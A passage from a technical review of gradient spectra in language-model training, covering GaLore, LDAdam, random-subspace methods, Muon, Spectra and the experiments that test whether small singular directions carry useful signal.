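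*Spectra* reports that the relative variance rises steadily with k, most steeply in the tail. If a direction has a relative variance of 16, it takes an average of 16 batches just to bring the typical fluctuation down to the size of the signal. The ratio would rise even if the noise were equal in every direction, because σₖ² falls, so the rise does not mean that the noise is larger in the tail. The reference gradient also contains noise, which enlarges its smallest singular values, so the true ratio in the tail may be even higher.

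Measuring a signal along a known direction is much easier than finding that direction. Take a 768 × 768 gradient whose entries have independent noise of standard deviation 1. Along any fixed pair of directions uₖ and vₖ, the noise also has standard deviation 1, so one batch is enough to measure a signal of size 20 to within about 5%. But the singular value decomposition of that batch's gradient can't find the signal's direction. The largest singular value of the noise matrix is about 2√768 ≈ 55, and random-matrix theory shows that the leading singular vectors of a large matrix like this carry almost no information about a single signal direction weaker than √768 ≈ 28.

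Many weak gradient components can matter together. Chaitanya and colleagues trained Pythia-70M further on mathematical text, code and Arabic Wikipedia, and took gradients from batches of 32,768 tokens at four points in each run. They compared the gradients from the two halves of a batch to estimate the noise in each weight matrix's gradient, and then estimated the largest singular value that this noise would produce. Between 94% and 97% of the gradient's singular values were at or below this limit, leaving an average of 15 to 32 directions per matrix above it.

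They then compared every direction with an independent reference gradient from 524,288 tokens. For a singular direction with vectors u and v, the alignment with the reference H is uᵀHv. A positive value means a small step against that direction would lower the loss on the reference data. In absolute terms, the average alignment was 33 to 92 times larger for directions above the noise limit than for those below it. But so many directions fell below the limit that together they supplied 15–26% of the total alignment. Their combined contribution was positive in all 24 matrices at every measurement.

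This share assumes that an update weights every direction equally, as Muon is designed to do. In the gradient itself, each direction is weighted by its singular value, so the weak directions contribute less. Some of the weak directions' alignment may also come from the spike, because noise tilts the estimated spike directions and leaves part of the spike's signal in the other directions. The noise limit also assumes independent noise of equal strength in every entry, which real gradients do not have.

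Unequal noise can cause a more serious problem for methods that keep only the leading directions. Suppose one entry of a 2 × 2 gradient contains noise of +1 or −1, the diagonally opposite entry contains a constant signal of 0.1, and the others are zero. The leading direction is always the noisy one, so a rank-one projection discards the signal at every step, however often the method recomputes the subspace. *Subspace Optimization for Large Language Models with Convergence Guarantees* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves with a counterexample that GaLore can fail to converge to the optimal solution. It also proves that GaLore does converge if the batches are large enough or if the noise is equally strong in all directions.

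## Training experiments that discard the small singular values

The counterexample of He and colleagues is an artificial problem on which GaLore never reaches the solution. On real language models, GaLore trains almost as well as ordinary Adam, although it discards most of the singular directions of every gradient. Several experiments test whether the discarded directions are useful by choosing the subspace differently or by adding the discarded part back.

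### How GaLore works

Adam stores two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient and one of its square, so they take twice as much memory as the weights. GaLore keeps these averages only inside a small subspace. For an m × n weight matrix with m ≤ n, the algorithm of Zhao and colleagues has four steps:

1. Every T training steps, compute the singular value decomposition of the current minibatch gradient G. Store its r leading left singular vectors as the columns of an m × r matrix P, and keep P until the next refresh.
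2. Project the gradient into the subspace: R = PᵀG, an r × n matrix.
3. Update Adam's two running averages with R and its squared entries. Divide the first average by the square root of the second to get an r × n matrix N.
4. Map the result back to full size and subtract ηαPN from the weights, where η is the learning rate and α a fixed scale factor.

In their main pretraining runs, T was 200 and α was 0.25. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix at rank 128, the optimiser stores:

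| | Adam | GaLore |
|---|---|---|
| Average gradient | 16.8 million numbers | 0.52 million |
| Average squared gradient | 16.8 million | 0.52 million |
| Projection matrix P | none | 0.52 million |
| Total | 33.6 million | 1.6 million |

At two bytes per number, Adam stores 67 MB and GaLore stores 3 MB. Both methods also store 34 MB of weights, so GaLore reduces the total by 64%. The saving is smaller at higher ranks. At rank 1,024, GaLore stores 12.6 million numbers for this matrix, three eighths as many as Adam.

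GaLore still computes the full gradient at every step. To save memory on gradients too, it can update each layer during the backward pass and then delete that layer's gradient.

### Results from 60 million to 7 billion parameters

In 2024, Zhao and colleagues trained Llama-style models on C4 web text and compared their perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token, where lower is better).

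| Model size | Rank / width | Adam | GaLore | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 128 / 256 | 34.06 | 34.88 | 34.99 |
| 130 million | 256 / 768 | 25.08 | 25.36 | 33.92 |
| 350 million | 256 / 1,024 | 18.80 | 18.95 | 25.58 |
| 1 billion | 512 / 2,048 | 15.56 | 15.64 | 19.21 |
| 7 billion (8-bit optimisers) | 1,024 / 4,096 | 14.61 | 14.65 | not tested |

The gap between GaLore and Adam shrank from 2.4% at 60 million parameters to 0.5% at one billion. When Shivagunde and colleagues repeated the three smallest comparisons, the gap stayed between 2.1% and 2.3%. Each of their results comes from a single run.

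These ranks, between a quarter and a half of the width, are not very low. Even in a square matrix of pure noise, the top quarter of the singular directions would hold 62% of the energy.

The 7-billion-parameter run used 19.7 billion tokens, far fewer than a typical pretraining run. *GaLore 2* (Su, Gu and colleagues, 2025) extended this to 500 billion tokens, again at rank 1,024. GaLore had a slightly higher validation loss than 8-bit Adam for the first 150 billion tokens and a lower one between about 200 and 380 billion, and the two finished with comparable losses. Average scores on downstream tasks were also similar, but many of these tasks don't distinguish the methods. For example, both models scored 51% on SST-2, a two-answer task, which is about what guessing would give.

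This run refreshed its subspace every 500 steps, so it used about 950 subspaces. Four non-overlapping subspaces of 1,024 dimensions would cover the whole width, so the total weight change could easily have full rank. Shivagunde and colleagues measured the total change in their smaller GaLore models and found that its singular values had a distribution close to that of ordinary training.

LoRA, in the last column of the table, instead restricts the total weight change. It freezes the starting weights W₀ and trains two thin matrices B and A, so the layer uses W₀ + BA and the total change has rank at most r throughout training. LoRA's success in fine-tuning shows that a useful low-rank weight change exists. It is not evidence about the rank of gradients, because a full-rank gradient can produce a low-rank change when the method allows only low-rank changes.

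He et al. show that between two refreshes, GaLore is equivalent to LoRA with B fixed at P and only A trained. The refreshes let GaLore leave the subspace, which LoRA can't do.

### What the success could mean

If every gradient had rank at most r, GaLore would discard nothing, because the leading singular directions would hold all the energy. The choice of subspace would matter greatly, since a random 128-dimensional subspace of 4,096 dimensions would hold only about 3% of the energy.

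But GaLore can also succeed without low-rank gradients. Suppose a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix W starts at zero and the loss is half its squared distance from the identity matrix. The first gradient has 4,096 equal singular values, so a rank-128 projection keeps only 1/32 of its energy. With plain gradient descent and a learning rate of 1, one projected step fits those 128 directions exactly. The gradient in those directions is then zero, so the next decomposition selects 128 others, and the loss reaches zero after 32 refreshes.

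Ordinary gradient descent would solve this problem in one step, whereas GaLore roughly matches Adam in the same number of steps. This may be partly because much of what GaLore discards is sampling noise. Adam's rescaling may also help. Just after a refresh, the i-th row of R is σᵢvᵢᵀ, so its entries are proportional to the singular value σᵢ. Adam divides each entry by its recent typical size, so weak directions inside the subspace get steps about as large as strong ones. The share of energy that GaLore keeps is therefore a poor measure of how much useful movement it keeps.

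### Random subspaces

Su and colleagues directly tested whether the leading singular directions matter by replacing them with random ones, which made training significantly worse across several Llama models. A faster decomposition that uses random numbers to approximate the gradient's leading directions matched the exact one and ran 15 times faster.

Fine-tuning gave a smaller difference. He et al. fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on the GLUE language tasks, using rank 4 for GaLore. The average score was 86.15 for ordinary training, 85.77 for GaLore and 84.72 for FLORA, which uses random projections. If FLORA also used rank 4, its subspace held about 0.5% of the gradient's energy at any time.

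Thomas attributes GaLore's success to the energy it captures rather than to a fixed low-rank structure. The subspaces from two batches share only a few dozen of their 128 directions, but each new subspace contains the spike and some part of the tail. Which part makes little difference, because the tail is nearly flat. During training of Pythia-1B at rank 128, the subspace kept changing, but its share of the gradient's energy stayed between 67% and 73%.

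These shares also show that the gradients were far from noise. In a 2,048 × 2,048 matrix of pure noise, the best 128 directions would hold about 21% of the energy, and a random subspace of that size would hold 6%. The captured energy is therefore similar only among subspaces that include the spike. A fully random subspace misses most of the spike's energy, which is consistent with the result of Su and colleagues.

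The energy shares appear to be for the same gradient that defined the subspace. Gradients later in the refresh interval contain different noise, so GaLore probably keeps less of their energy, judging by the Llama measurements of Rajabi and colleagues.

### When the leading directions are noise

The leading directions can lose their advantage late in training. Near a minimum, the true gradient shrinks but the sampling noise does not, so the leading directions can consist mostly of noise, as in the earlier 2 × 2 example with one noisy entry.

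In He and colleagues' counterexample, the loss depends only on the first n − r rows of an n × n weight matrix, while the minibatch noise affects only the last r rows. Once the noise is larger than the true gradient, all r leading directions come from the noise, and the rows that determine the loss stop changing. They prove that for some such problem, the squared length of the true gradient stays above a fixed positive number at every step. This result holds for every rank below full, every refresh interval and every optimiser that works inside the subspace.

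GoLore instead draws a random subspace at each refresh. On average, this subspace contains a fraction r/m of the true gradient's energy regardless of the noise, so no direction is missed for long. With momentum SGD, GoLore provably converges at the same rate in the number of steps T as full training, with an error proportional to 1/√T. But the guarantee is much weaker at low rank, because the noise term in the bound grows as (m/r)^(7/4). At rank 128 and width 4,096, this term is about 430 times larger than at full rank. The bound is an upper limit and doesn't predict how much slower training will be.

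Because the leading directions contain signal early in training, He and colleagues recommend starting with GaLore and switching to GoLore near the end. Using GoLore for the last 20% of steps raised the average GLUE score from 85.77 to 86.03. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, using it for the last 30% of steps improved a 13-billion-parameter model's score from 79.8% to 82.0%. In pretraining a 60-million-parameter model, perplexity dropped sharply after the switch.

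These results are consistent with those of Su and colleagues if the best choice of subspace depends on the stage of training. Su and colleagues found that random subspaces did worse than the leading directions. Thomas also suggests that the best choice depends on the stage, because he found that two halves of a batch agree less as training proceeds. A direct test would compare the two kinds of subspace at several points in one run with the same batch size.

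### Stabilising the subspace or carrying the optimiser's state

Another problem is that a refresh changes the direction each row of R describes, but GaLore continues the same running averages. One remedy is to keep the subspace fixed, and another is to convert the averages to the new coordinates.

Thomas tested both by training Pythia-1B from scratch on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, for 40,000 steps at rank 128. To steady the subspace, he computed it from a running average of GGᵀ instead of a single gradient. Perplexity was 21.09 without averaging, between 21.03 and 21.07 when averaging over roughly 10, 100 or 1,000 steps, and 21.39 when averaging over 10,000 steps. Each result comes from one run, and perplexity had a standard deviation of 0.17 across repeated runs of ordinary GaLore with these settings, so the small differences are probably due to chance.

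Thomas attributes the lack of clear benefit from averaging to a subspace that kept moving. He reports that even with the longest average, it moved by 84% of the maximum distance at each refresh. This is surprising because the refreshes were 160 steps apart and each one replaced only about 1.6% of the averaged matrix. Matching singular vectors one by one may have inflated the figure, as with his other measurements during training.

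The other remedy comes from *LDAdam* (Robert, Safaryan and colleagues, 2024), which multiplies the average gradient by U_newᵀU_old, where U_old and U_new are the old and new projection matrices. This converts the average to the new coordinates and drops whatever lies outside the new subspace. A more complicated rule converts the average of squares.

LDAdam also uses error feedback, which saves the part of the gradient that the projection removes and adds it to the next gradient. For example, suppose every gradient has singular values 1 and 0.3 in the same two directions, and the method keeps only the larger component. The weaker direction would never contribute without error feedback, but with it the saved part grows to 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 over the first three steps. At the fourth step the weaker component reaches 1.2, so the method uses it for the update and saves the stronger component, which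 then enters the fifth update with size 2.

Thomas compared LDAdam with GaLore at two values of β₂, which controls how many steps Adam's average of squared gradients covers. It covers about 1,000 steps at 0.999 and about 100 at 0.99. The table gives the mean perplexity of three runs. The learning rate rose faster at the start than in the averaging experiment, so the results can't be compared with that experiment's.

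| | β₂ = 0.999 | β₂ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| GaLore | 22.07 | 19.28 |
| LDAdam | 18.73 | 16.92 |

At the usual setting of 0.999, LDAdam lowered perplexity from 22.07 to 18.73. Shortening GaLore's memory was nearly as effective, which supports the idea that old averages become misleading after a refresh. Ordinary Adam, which has no refreshes, did better at 0.999 in separate, shorter runs. No ordinary Adam run had the same settings and length, so the table does not show how much the projection itself raises perplexity.

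Thomas notes that his experiment does not separate the effects of converting the averages and of error feedback. This matters for the question of rank because error feedback returns the directions that the projection discarded, whereas converting the averages corrects the optimiser's records.

### Putting the discarded part back

Robert and colleagues had already run LDAdam without error feedback, which partly separates the two effects. The table gives perplexity on C4 for their models, which had 130 and 350 million parameters.

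| Model and rank | Adam | GaLore | LDAdam without error feedback | LDAdam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 million, rank 256 | 24.64 | 26.04 | 25.32 | 22.65 |
| 350 million, rank 256 | 18.08 | 20.03 | 19.85 | 17.30 |
| 130 million, rank 8 | 24.64 | 67.78 | 45.17 | 23.82 |

At rank 256, error feedback accounts for 79% of LDAdam's improvement over GaLore in the smaller model and 93% in the larger one. The rest is the combined effect of converting the averages and adjusting the subspace at every step. At rank 8, about 1% of the smaller model's width, training worked well only with error feedback.

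So the discarded directions contained a signal that the models needed. LDAdam succeeds at rank 8 because it adds the rest of the gradient back in later steps, so its success does not show that eight directions are enough. LDAdam also beat Adam in these runs. A perfect copy of Adam would only match it, so some of LDAdam's advantage must have another source. Robert and colleagues suggest that the compression acts as regularisation.

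Error feedback requires a full-size buffer. LDAdam stores it in the memory normally used to accumulate gradients, so the buffer takes no extra memory if the program keeps full gradients anyway. But this means LDAdam can't delete each layer's gradient during the backward pass, as GaLore does.

*PowerSGD* (Vogels, Karimireddy and Jaggi, 2019), an older method for reducing communication between computers, also relies on error feedback. With 16 GPUs exchanging rank-two approximations of gradients, it cut the data sent by a factor of 136 and reached 94.4% image-classification accuracy, compared with 94.3% for SGD. However, *From PowerSGD to PowerSGD+* (2025) proves that PowerSGD can fail to converge even with error feedback.

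Rajabi and colleagues tested the subspace and the discarded signal together. They compared four ways of updating the subspace:

- **Decomposition:** take the leading directions of the current gradient, as GaLore does.
- **Tracking:** rotate the previous subspace slightly to reduce its error on the current gradient.
- **Random walk:** start from the leading directions of the first gradient and then move the subspace in random directions.
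- **Random jump:** draw an unrelated subspace each time.

They ran each of these alone, with converted Adam averages, with recovery of the lost signal, and with both. The recovery step takes the part of the gradient outside the subspace, scales each column by the same factor by which Adam scaled that column inside the subspace, and adds the result to the weight update.

Tracking gave the lowest loss without either addition (converting the averages or recovering the lost signal). Conversion usually helped more than recovery, but recovery helped more for random jumps. With both additions, the random methods matched or slightly beat tracking. Rajabi and colleagues conclude that the choice of subspace hardly matters.

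That conclusion holds only with the recovery step, and then the method no longer discards anything. The update can have full rank, and the subspace only determines which components Adam adjusts entry by entry and which it scales by column. The experiment does not show that a random low-rank part of the gradient is sufficient, and it suggests the opposite, because random jumps depended most on the recovery step.

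Their comparison of complete methods on a one-billion-parameter Llama model supports the same conclusion. After 10,000 steps, the validation loss was 4.10 for both AdamW and LDAdam, 3.86 for the random walk with both additions, and 3.87 for random jumps with both additions. GaLore, which permanently discards the remainder, reached 6.17. APOLLO, which uses the whole gradient but scales it by column, reached 5.71, so keeping every direction does not by itself ensure a low loss.

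The gap between GaLore and AdamW is far wider in Rajabi and colleagues' runs than in Zhao and colleagues' runs at the same model size. Rajabi and colleagues used short runs and small batches, in which noise makes up more of the leading directions. Differences in tuning may also have contributed.

### Restricting the output layer

Godey and Artzi limited the gradient by changing the network's design instead of the optimiser. They trained eight language models of about two billion parameters, each with a transformer of width 4,096 and a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. The models differed only in the output matrix, which was a product of two thinner matrices with an inner dimension D between 32 and 4,096. In the backward pass, every error vector therefore passes through a D-dimensional space before it reaches the transformer.

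Models with larger D learned faster. The model with D = 4,096 needed 700 million tokens to reach the loss that the model with D = 32 reached after about 11 billion, or 16 times as many. Even between D = 2,048 and D = 4,096, the average downstream score differed by 0.55 points.

The slowdown could also arise because a narrow output layer limits what the model can express. The matrix of the model's log-probabilities across all contexts has rank at most D + 1, or 33 when D = 32. This limit may prevent the model from reaching a low loss, however well it trains. Godey and Artzi prove that two dimensions are enough to give the most likely token in each context the right probability to any precision. But the training loss also depends on the probabilities of the less likely tokens, so the rank limit can still raise the loss.

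To remove this limit, they invented a language called SpamLang, in which every sequence repeats one randomly chosen symbol. In principle, a transformer can predict these sequences almost perfectly with any vocabulary size. They trained models of width 576 on 41 million tokens with vocabularies of 1,024 to 131,072 symbols. Learning became harder as the vocabulary grew, and with the largest vocabulary the model did not converge properly at any learning rate they tried. The trained model repeated a symbol a few times and then switched to others.

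The model can represent a good solution at every vocabulary size, so limited expressiveness can't explain the failure. A gradient bottleneck could, but so could having fewer training examples of each symbol. Each symbol appears about 40,000 times in the training data when the vocabulary has 1,024 symbols, but only about 300 times when it has 131,072. Varying the width while keeping the vocabulary and data fixed would test the bottleneck more directly.

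## Training experiments that rebalance the singular values

GaLore keeps the largest singular values of a gradient and discards the rest. Spectral optimisers instead keep every singular direction and raise the small singular values until all directions have equal weight in the update. This often makes training faster, although it would be expected to make training worse if the directions with small singular values contained only noise. Researchers disagree about why it helps.

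### The spectral update and Muon

The spectral update replaces every nonzero singular value of G with 1. In place of σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, the optimiser uses

P = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

and subtracts ηP from the weights. For example, the gradient with rows (5.28, 2.96) and (6.04, 5.28) has singular values 10 and 1:

G = 10 · (0.6, 0.8)(0.8, 0.6)ᵀ + 1 · (0.8, −0.6)(0.6, −0.8)ᵀ.

Setting both singular values to 1 gives a matrix P with rows (0.96, −0.28) and (0.28, 0.96). The leading direction holds 99% of the energy in G but only 50% of the energy in P. The top-right entry is positive in G and negative in P, so the spectral step raises that weight, although lowering it alone would reduce the loss.

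Keller Jordan and his collaborators introduced Muon in 2024. It applies the spectral update to momentum, and only in the hidden layers. Computing a singular value decomposition at every step would be too slow, so Muon approximates P with the Newton–Schulz iteration, which needs only matrix multiplications. It first divides the momentum matrix by its Frobenius norm, which puts all the singular values between 0 and 1. It then repeats a polynomial step, which Magakyan, Parrilo and Ozdaglar (2026), in *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon*, give in its basic form as

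X → 2X − 1.5(XXᵀ)X + 0.5(XXᵀ)²X.

In exact arithmetic, this step keeps the singular directions and changes each singular value x to 2x − 1.5x³ + 0.5x⁵. The example starts with singular values of 0.995 and 0.0995. The larger one stays close to 1, while the smaller one rises to 0.198, 0.384, 0.687, 0.964 and 1.000 in five steps. Each step at most doubles a singular value, so one that starts at 0.003 is still below 0.1 after five steps. Practical versions use coefficients that raise small values faster. Jordan found that the final values could differ from 1 by up to about 0.3 without harming training.

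Jordan inspected the updates that momentum SGD and Adam produce for transformers and found them almost low rank, with a few directions dominating the changes to all neurons. This motivated him to equalise the singular values, which he speculated strengthens rare directions that are small in the update but important for learning.

Magakyan and colleagues list Kimi-K2, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among the large models trained with Muon. In *Spectral Allocation*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared Muon with AdamW in smaller, controlled runs on web text. They tuned both optimisers separately for each batch size at 124 million parameters, then used standard rules to scale the settings to larger models.

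| Model | Sequences per batch | AdamW loss | Muon loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 1,024 | 3.211 | 3.162 | 0.048 |
| 124 million | 4,096 | 3.305 | 3.195 | 0.110 |
| 1 billion | 1,024 | 2.760 | 2.725 | 0.035 |
| 1 billion | 4,096 | 2.807 | 2.741 | 0.065 |

Each result comes from one run. Muon's advantage roughly doubled when the batch was four times larger. Gradients from larger batches contain less noise, so more of the tail is signal. But larger batches also allow fewer steps for the same number of tokens, which may hurt AdamW more than Muon.

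### Nuclear rank against stable rank

Davis and Drusvyatskiy derive a condition for when a spectral step should beat an ordinary gradient step. Consider a layer with squared loss, ‖WH − Y‖²/(2N), where the columns of H are the N layer inputs, Y holds the targets and ‖·‖² is the energy of a matrix. Subtracting U from W changes the loss by exactly

−G·U + ‖UH‖²/(2N),

where G·U is the sum of the products of matching entries. The first term is the decrease that the gradient predicts, and the second is the cost of curvature. Let s be the largest singular value of H. Each method uses a different upper limit on the cost to choose its step length:

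- **Gradient step, U = ηG.** Multiplying by H increases the energy of a matrix by a factor of at most s², so the cost is at most η²s²‖G‖²/(2N). The predicted decrease is η‖G‖². The best choice is η = N/s², which guarantees a decrease of N‖G‖²/(2s²).
- **Spectral step, U = ηP.** P cannot lengthen any input, so the cost is at most η²‖H‖²/(2N). The predicted decrease is η(σ₁ + σ₂ + …). The best η guarantees a decrease of N(σ₁ + σ₂ + …)²/(2‖H‖²).

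Dividing the second guarantee by the first gives

[(σ₁ + σ₂ + …)²/‖G‖²] / [‖H‖²/s²] = nuclear rank of G / stable rank of H.

The spectral step therefore has the better guarantee when the gradient's nuclear rank exceeds the stable rank of the layer inputs. The 2 × 2 gradient has a nuclear rank of 11²/101, or about 1.2, so the inputs would need a stable rank below about 1.2. For the earlier matrix with one singular value of 10 and ninety-nine of 1, the stable rank only needs to be below about 60.

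When G has exactly rank one, P is G divided by its only nonzero singular value, so the two updates point in the same direction and can differ only in length. The nuclear rank is then 1, and a stable rank is never below 1, so the spectral guarantee can't be better.

These are lower limits on how much a single step decreases the loss, and the actual decreases may rank differently. For squared loss, the gradient step above can achieve at most twice its guarantee, so the spectral step does at least as well if the nuclear rank is at least twice the stable rank. A gradient step of another length might still do better. Davis and Drusvyatskiy extend the condition to every layer of a transformer, but they describe it as a heuristic because Muon uses momentum and is usually compared with AdamW rather than gradient descent.

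The guarantee also applies only to the loss on the batch that produced the gradient. The earlier pure-noise gradient from random ReLU inputs has a nuclear rank of 161, and its inputs have a stable rank of about 3.1, so the condition predicts an advantage of about 50 to 1 for the spectral step. But neither step should lower the loss on new data, on average, so a high nuclear rank is not evidence of signal in the tail.

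### Tests of the condition

Davis and Drusvyatskiy first tested the condition without sampling noise. They trained a 100 × 100 matrix on 400 fixed examples of random ReLU features, with targets from another random matrix. The gradient's nuclear rank stayed above the stable rank of the inputs, and spectral descent reduced the loss far faster than gradient descent, as the condition predicts. When they replaced ReLU with SwiGLU, which removes the mean spike, the nuclear rank fell below the stable rank, and gradient descent reached a much lower loss in far fewer steps, again as predicted.

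In a small GPT-style model, the condition held by a wide margin for the attention and feedforward matrices. The predicted advantage was smaller for the embedding, whose inputs had a stable rank of about 26, with a ratio that rose from about 4 to about 15 during training. But applying Muon-style updates to the embedding barely changed the training curves. This doesn't contradict the condition, because the comparison was with an AdamW-style update, but it does show that the ratio is a poor guide to the size of the benefit in practice.

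Davis and Drusvyatskiy also discuss an ablation in which Wang and colleagues trained 160-million-parameter models with and without gated feedforward layers. The table gives validation loss after 10,000 steps.

| Where Muon replaces Adam | Ordinary feedforward layers | Gated feedforward layers |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 3.924 | 3.884 |
| Second feedforward matrix only | 3.702 | 3.784 |
| All attention and feedforward matrices | 3.565 | 3.513 |

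Switching only the second feedforward matrix to Muon gave 62% of the full improvement in the ordinary model but 27% in the gated one. This fits the theory, because gated units should give that matrix inputs with a higher stable rank. But the full improvement was slightly larger in the gated model (0.371 versus 0.359), so Muon's overall advantage does not depend on a ReLU-like mean spike in that matrix's inputs.

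### Shrinking only the spike

*Spectra* instead proposes that the main problem is the spike, and that amplifying the whole tail mostly amplifies noise. Its optimiser, also called Spectra, estimates the leading 1.5% of the momentum's singular directions, lowers their singular values to the root-mean-square value of the others, and leaves the others unchanged. For example, if the momentum has singular values 10, 1 and 0.1, and the spike is just the first direction, Muon changes the values to 1, 1 and 1, whereas Spectra changes them to 0.71, 1 and 0.1.

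Spectra then rescales the whole update to a fixed size, which enlarges the tail. If the spike holds half of the momentum's energy, as *Spectra* measured for Qwen3-0.6B, shrinking it removes nearly half of the total energy. Restoring the original size then makes every tail component about 1.4 times larger. The tail is "unamplified" only in that its singular values keep their sizes relative to one another.

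The main test trained LLaMA3-8B on 50 billion tokens:

| | AdamW | Muon | Spectra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final loss | 2.63 | 2.60 | 2.59 |
| Average accuracy on seven tasks | 56.39% | 57.35% | 58.01% |

Muon achieved three quarters of Spectra's reduction in loss, so most of the benefit does not depend on how an optimiser treats the tail's singular values. The abstract of *Spectra* reports that the LLaMA model reached AdamW's loss 30% faster, but the results section gives this figure for Qwen3-0.6B. Spectra's calculations ran 5.1 times faster than Muon's, but on Qwen3-0.6B this shortened a whole training step by only 2.3%, because the optimiser takes up little of each step.

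In one ablation on Qwen3-0.6B, increasing the share of directions that were shrunk from 1.5% to 15% changed average accuracy by at most 0.25 points, so the benefit seems to come from the first few directions. In another, estimating the spike with eight rounds of power iteration instead of one lowered accuracy from 50.7% to 49.2%. This drop is surprising if removing the spike accurately is what helps, though most of it came from a single task, BoolQ.

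To explain AdamW's disadvantage, *Spectra* compares tail updates under AdamW's usual denominator with those under a denominator that excludes the spike. The tail updates were about 100 times larger with the spike excluded. This figure is hard to interpret because excluding the spike leaves negative numbers whose square roots are undefined, so the result depends on how the calculation treats them. The negative numbers arise because AdamW's average of squared gradients is a positive matrix, so its first right singular vector has entries of only one sign. Removing the leading components leaves rows perpendicular to that vector, and any such row that is nonzero must contain negative numbers.

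### Does Newton–Schulz disturb the tail?

*Spectra* also argues that Newton–Schulz itself damages the tail. It compared each singular direction of a gradient with the closest one in the Newton–Schulz output. Their cosine similarity was around 0.85 for the leading directions but fell towards 0.1 in the tail.

These numbers do not show that the update is wrong, because the iteration makes the singular values nearly equal, and a matrix with equal singular values has no unique singular directions. For example, any set of perpendicular unit vectors can serve as singular directions of the identity matrix. Rounding errors that barely change the matrix can therefore change its singular directions completely. In 1,024 dimensions, the width of Qwen3-0.6B, the closest match between unrelated sets of directions has a cosine of about 0.11, so arbitrary directions would produce a value near 0.1.

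A direct test would keep the original singular vectors uᵢ and vᵢ and compute uᵢᵀXvᵢ, where X is the Newton–Schulz output. If this number is close to 1, the iteration has treated direction i correctly. A low value would mean either that the iteration distorted the direction or that the singular value was too small for the iteration to raise.

### Step size and tuning

Muon's advantage has at least four possible explanations, and each needs a different control.

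| Possible explanation | Control |
|---|---|
| Better step sizes | Give every method's updates the same overall size |
| A poorly tuned competitor | Search equally widely for each method's learning rate |
| Less movement along a steeply curved spike | Shrink the spike but keep the tail's relative singular values |
| Useful signal in the tail | Delete the tail or replace it with random directions, keeping the update size fixed |

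*Towards Understanding the Power and Limits of the Muon Optimizer* (2026) points out that Muon changes the size of an update as well as its spectrum. If a gradient becomes 100 times smaller, a plain gradient step shrinks by the same factor but a spectral step does not. Comparing Muon with plain SGD therefore cannot isolate the effect of rebalancing.

AdamW also normalises its updates, so it is a fairer comparison once the update sizes match. The squared entries of an m × n spectral update with m ≤ n sum to m, so its root-mean-square entry is 1/√n. PyTorch offers a version of Muon that multiplies the update by 0.2√n, which raises the root-mean-square entry to 0.2 to match AdamW. This controls the average size, but the best learning rate may still differ.

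Small experiments show the effect of tuning. *The Active Ingredient in Muon's Grokking* (2026) trained networks on modular addition, where good test accuracy can appear long after the network has memorised its training data. Equalising the singular values without Muon's additional scaling worked about as well as full Muon. Muon reached the accuracy threshold sooner than AdamW at a learning rate of 0.0003. This lead disappeared at 0.003, although AdamW was less stable at that rate.

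*Spectra* compares its optimiser with AdamW at four learning rates, but that sweep excludes Muon. Its tables of training settings don't list the learning rates for the main runs. The 0.01 difference in loss between Spectra and Muon on LLaMA3-8B could easily come from tuning.

In *Delving into Muon and Beyond*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of rebalancing by raising every singular value to a power p. A singular value of 1 stays at 1, while a value of 10 becomes 3.2 at p = 1/2, 1.8 at p = 1/4, and 1 at p = 0. They applied the power to plain momentum and to momentum after Adam's entry-by-entry division, with separate learning rates for matrices and vectors.

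In one set of runs by Qi and colleagues, plain momentum ended at a loss of 3.09 without rebalancing and between 2.88 and 2.90 with any of the three powers below 1. With Adam's division applied first, all four versions ended between 2.87 and 2.88. So rebalancing helped plain momentum a great deal but added almost nothing to Adam. This conflicts with the clear advantage over AdamW that Wu and colleagues found. Qi and colleagues turned off weight decay and other common additions, which may partly explain the disagreement.

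### Curvature along the spike

Rebalancing could help because the loss curves steeply along the spike. *Why Muon Outperforms Adam* (2026) analyses a model with a group of high-curvature directions and a group of low-curvature ones. Suppose 1.5% of the directions have curvature 100 and the rest have curvature 1. If 60% of a gradient's energy lies in the high-curvature group, the average curvature along a gradient step is 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 1 = 60.4. A spectral step puts only 1.5% of its energy in that group, so its average is about 2.5. A spectral step can therefore be much longer than a gradient step before it overshoots.

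Wu and colleagues measured the best step along each singular direction in a 64-million-parameter model. They took the k-th direction from all 72 weight matrices together and estimated the slope and curvature of the loss on data not used to compute the latest gradient. The best step is the slope divided by the curvature. For example, a direction with slope 1 and curvature 100 has a best step of 0.01, which lowers the loss by 1²/(2 × 100) = 0.005. A direction with a tenth of the slope and curvature 2 has a best step of 0.05, which lowers the loss by 0.0025. The second direction lowers the loss half as much as the first, although it has only 1% as much gradient energy.

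The measured pattern was similar. The best step for the leading direction was close to the one Muon already used. For the second direction, the best step was about five times larger once the pattern had settled, and it rose further before levelling off across most of the tail. Ordinary momentum takes its largest steps where the best step is smallest. Adam made the tail about ten times stronger relative to the spike than momentum SGD did, but the spike still dominated.

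Only 0.52% of the measurements lacked a downhill slope or positive curvature. This suggests that the tail contains signal as well as noise, although each measurement combined 72 directions, some of which could be pure noise. The curvature and signal explanations are compatible, because weak directions can be useful when their low curvature allows larger steps.

Wu and colleagues then made every direction except the leading one several times as large as in Muon. With this change, models from 124 million to one billion parameters reached Muon's final loss with 13–22% fewer tokens. A version that raised the singular values gradually over the leading directions used 13–24% fewer tokens. Like Spectra, these methods strengthen the tail relative to the spike, but they also make the tail's singular values equal.

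### Removing the tail

Magakyan and colleagues tested the effect of the tail more directly by giving equal weight to the leading directions of Muon's momentum and dropping the rest. They trained models with 77, 160 and 354 million parameters.

| Share of directions kept | Result compared with full Muon |
|---|---|
| 90% | Almost identical |
| 50% | Slightly worse |
| 25% | About 10–20% less token-efficient |
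| 10% | About 50% less token-efficient |

The gap also appeared in runs that used full Muon for the first 125 or 250 steps and then switched to 10% of the directions, so it does not come only from the start of training. At width 1,024, 10% is about 102 directions, far more than a spike of 1.5%, so the directions beyond those 102 must also be useful, unless the gap comes from step size. Dropping 90% of the directions leaves a tenth of the update's energy, so a fair comparison needs a separately tuned learning rate or a fixed update size.

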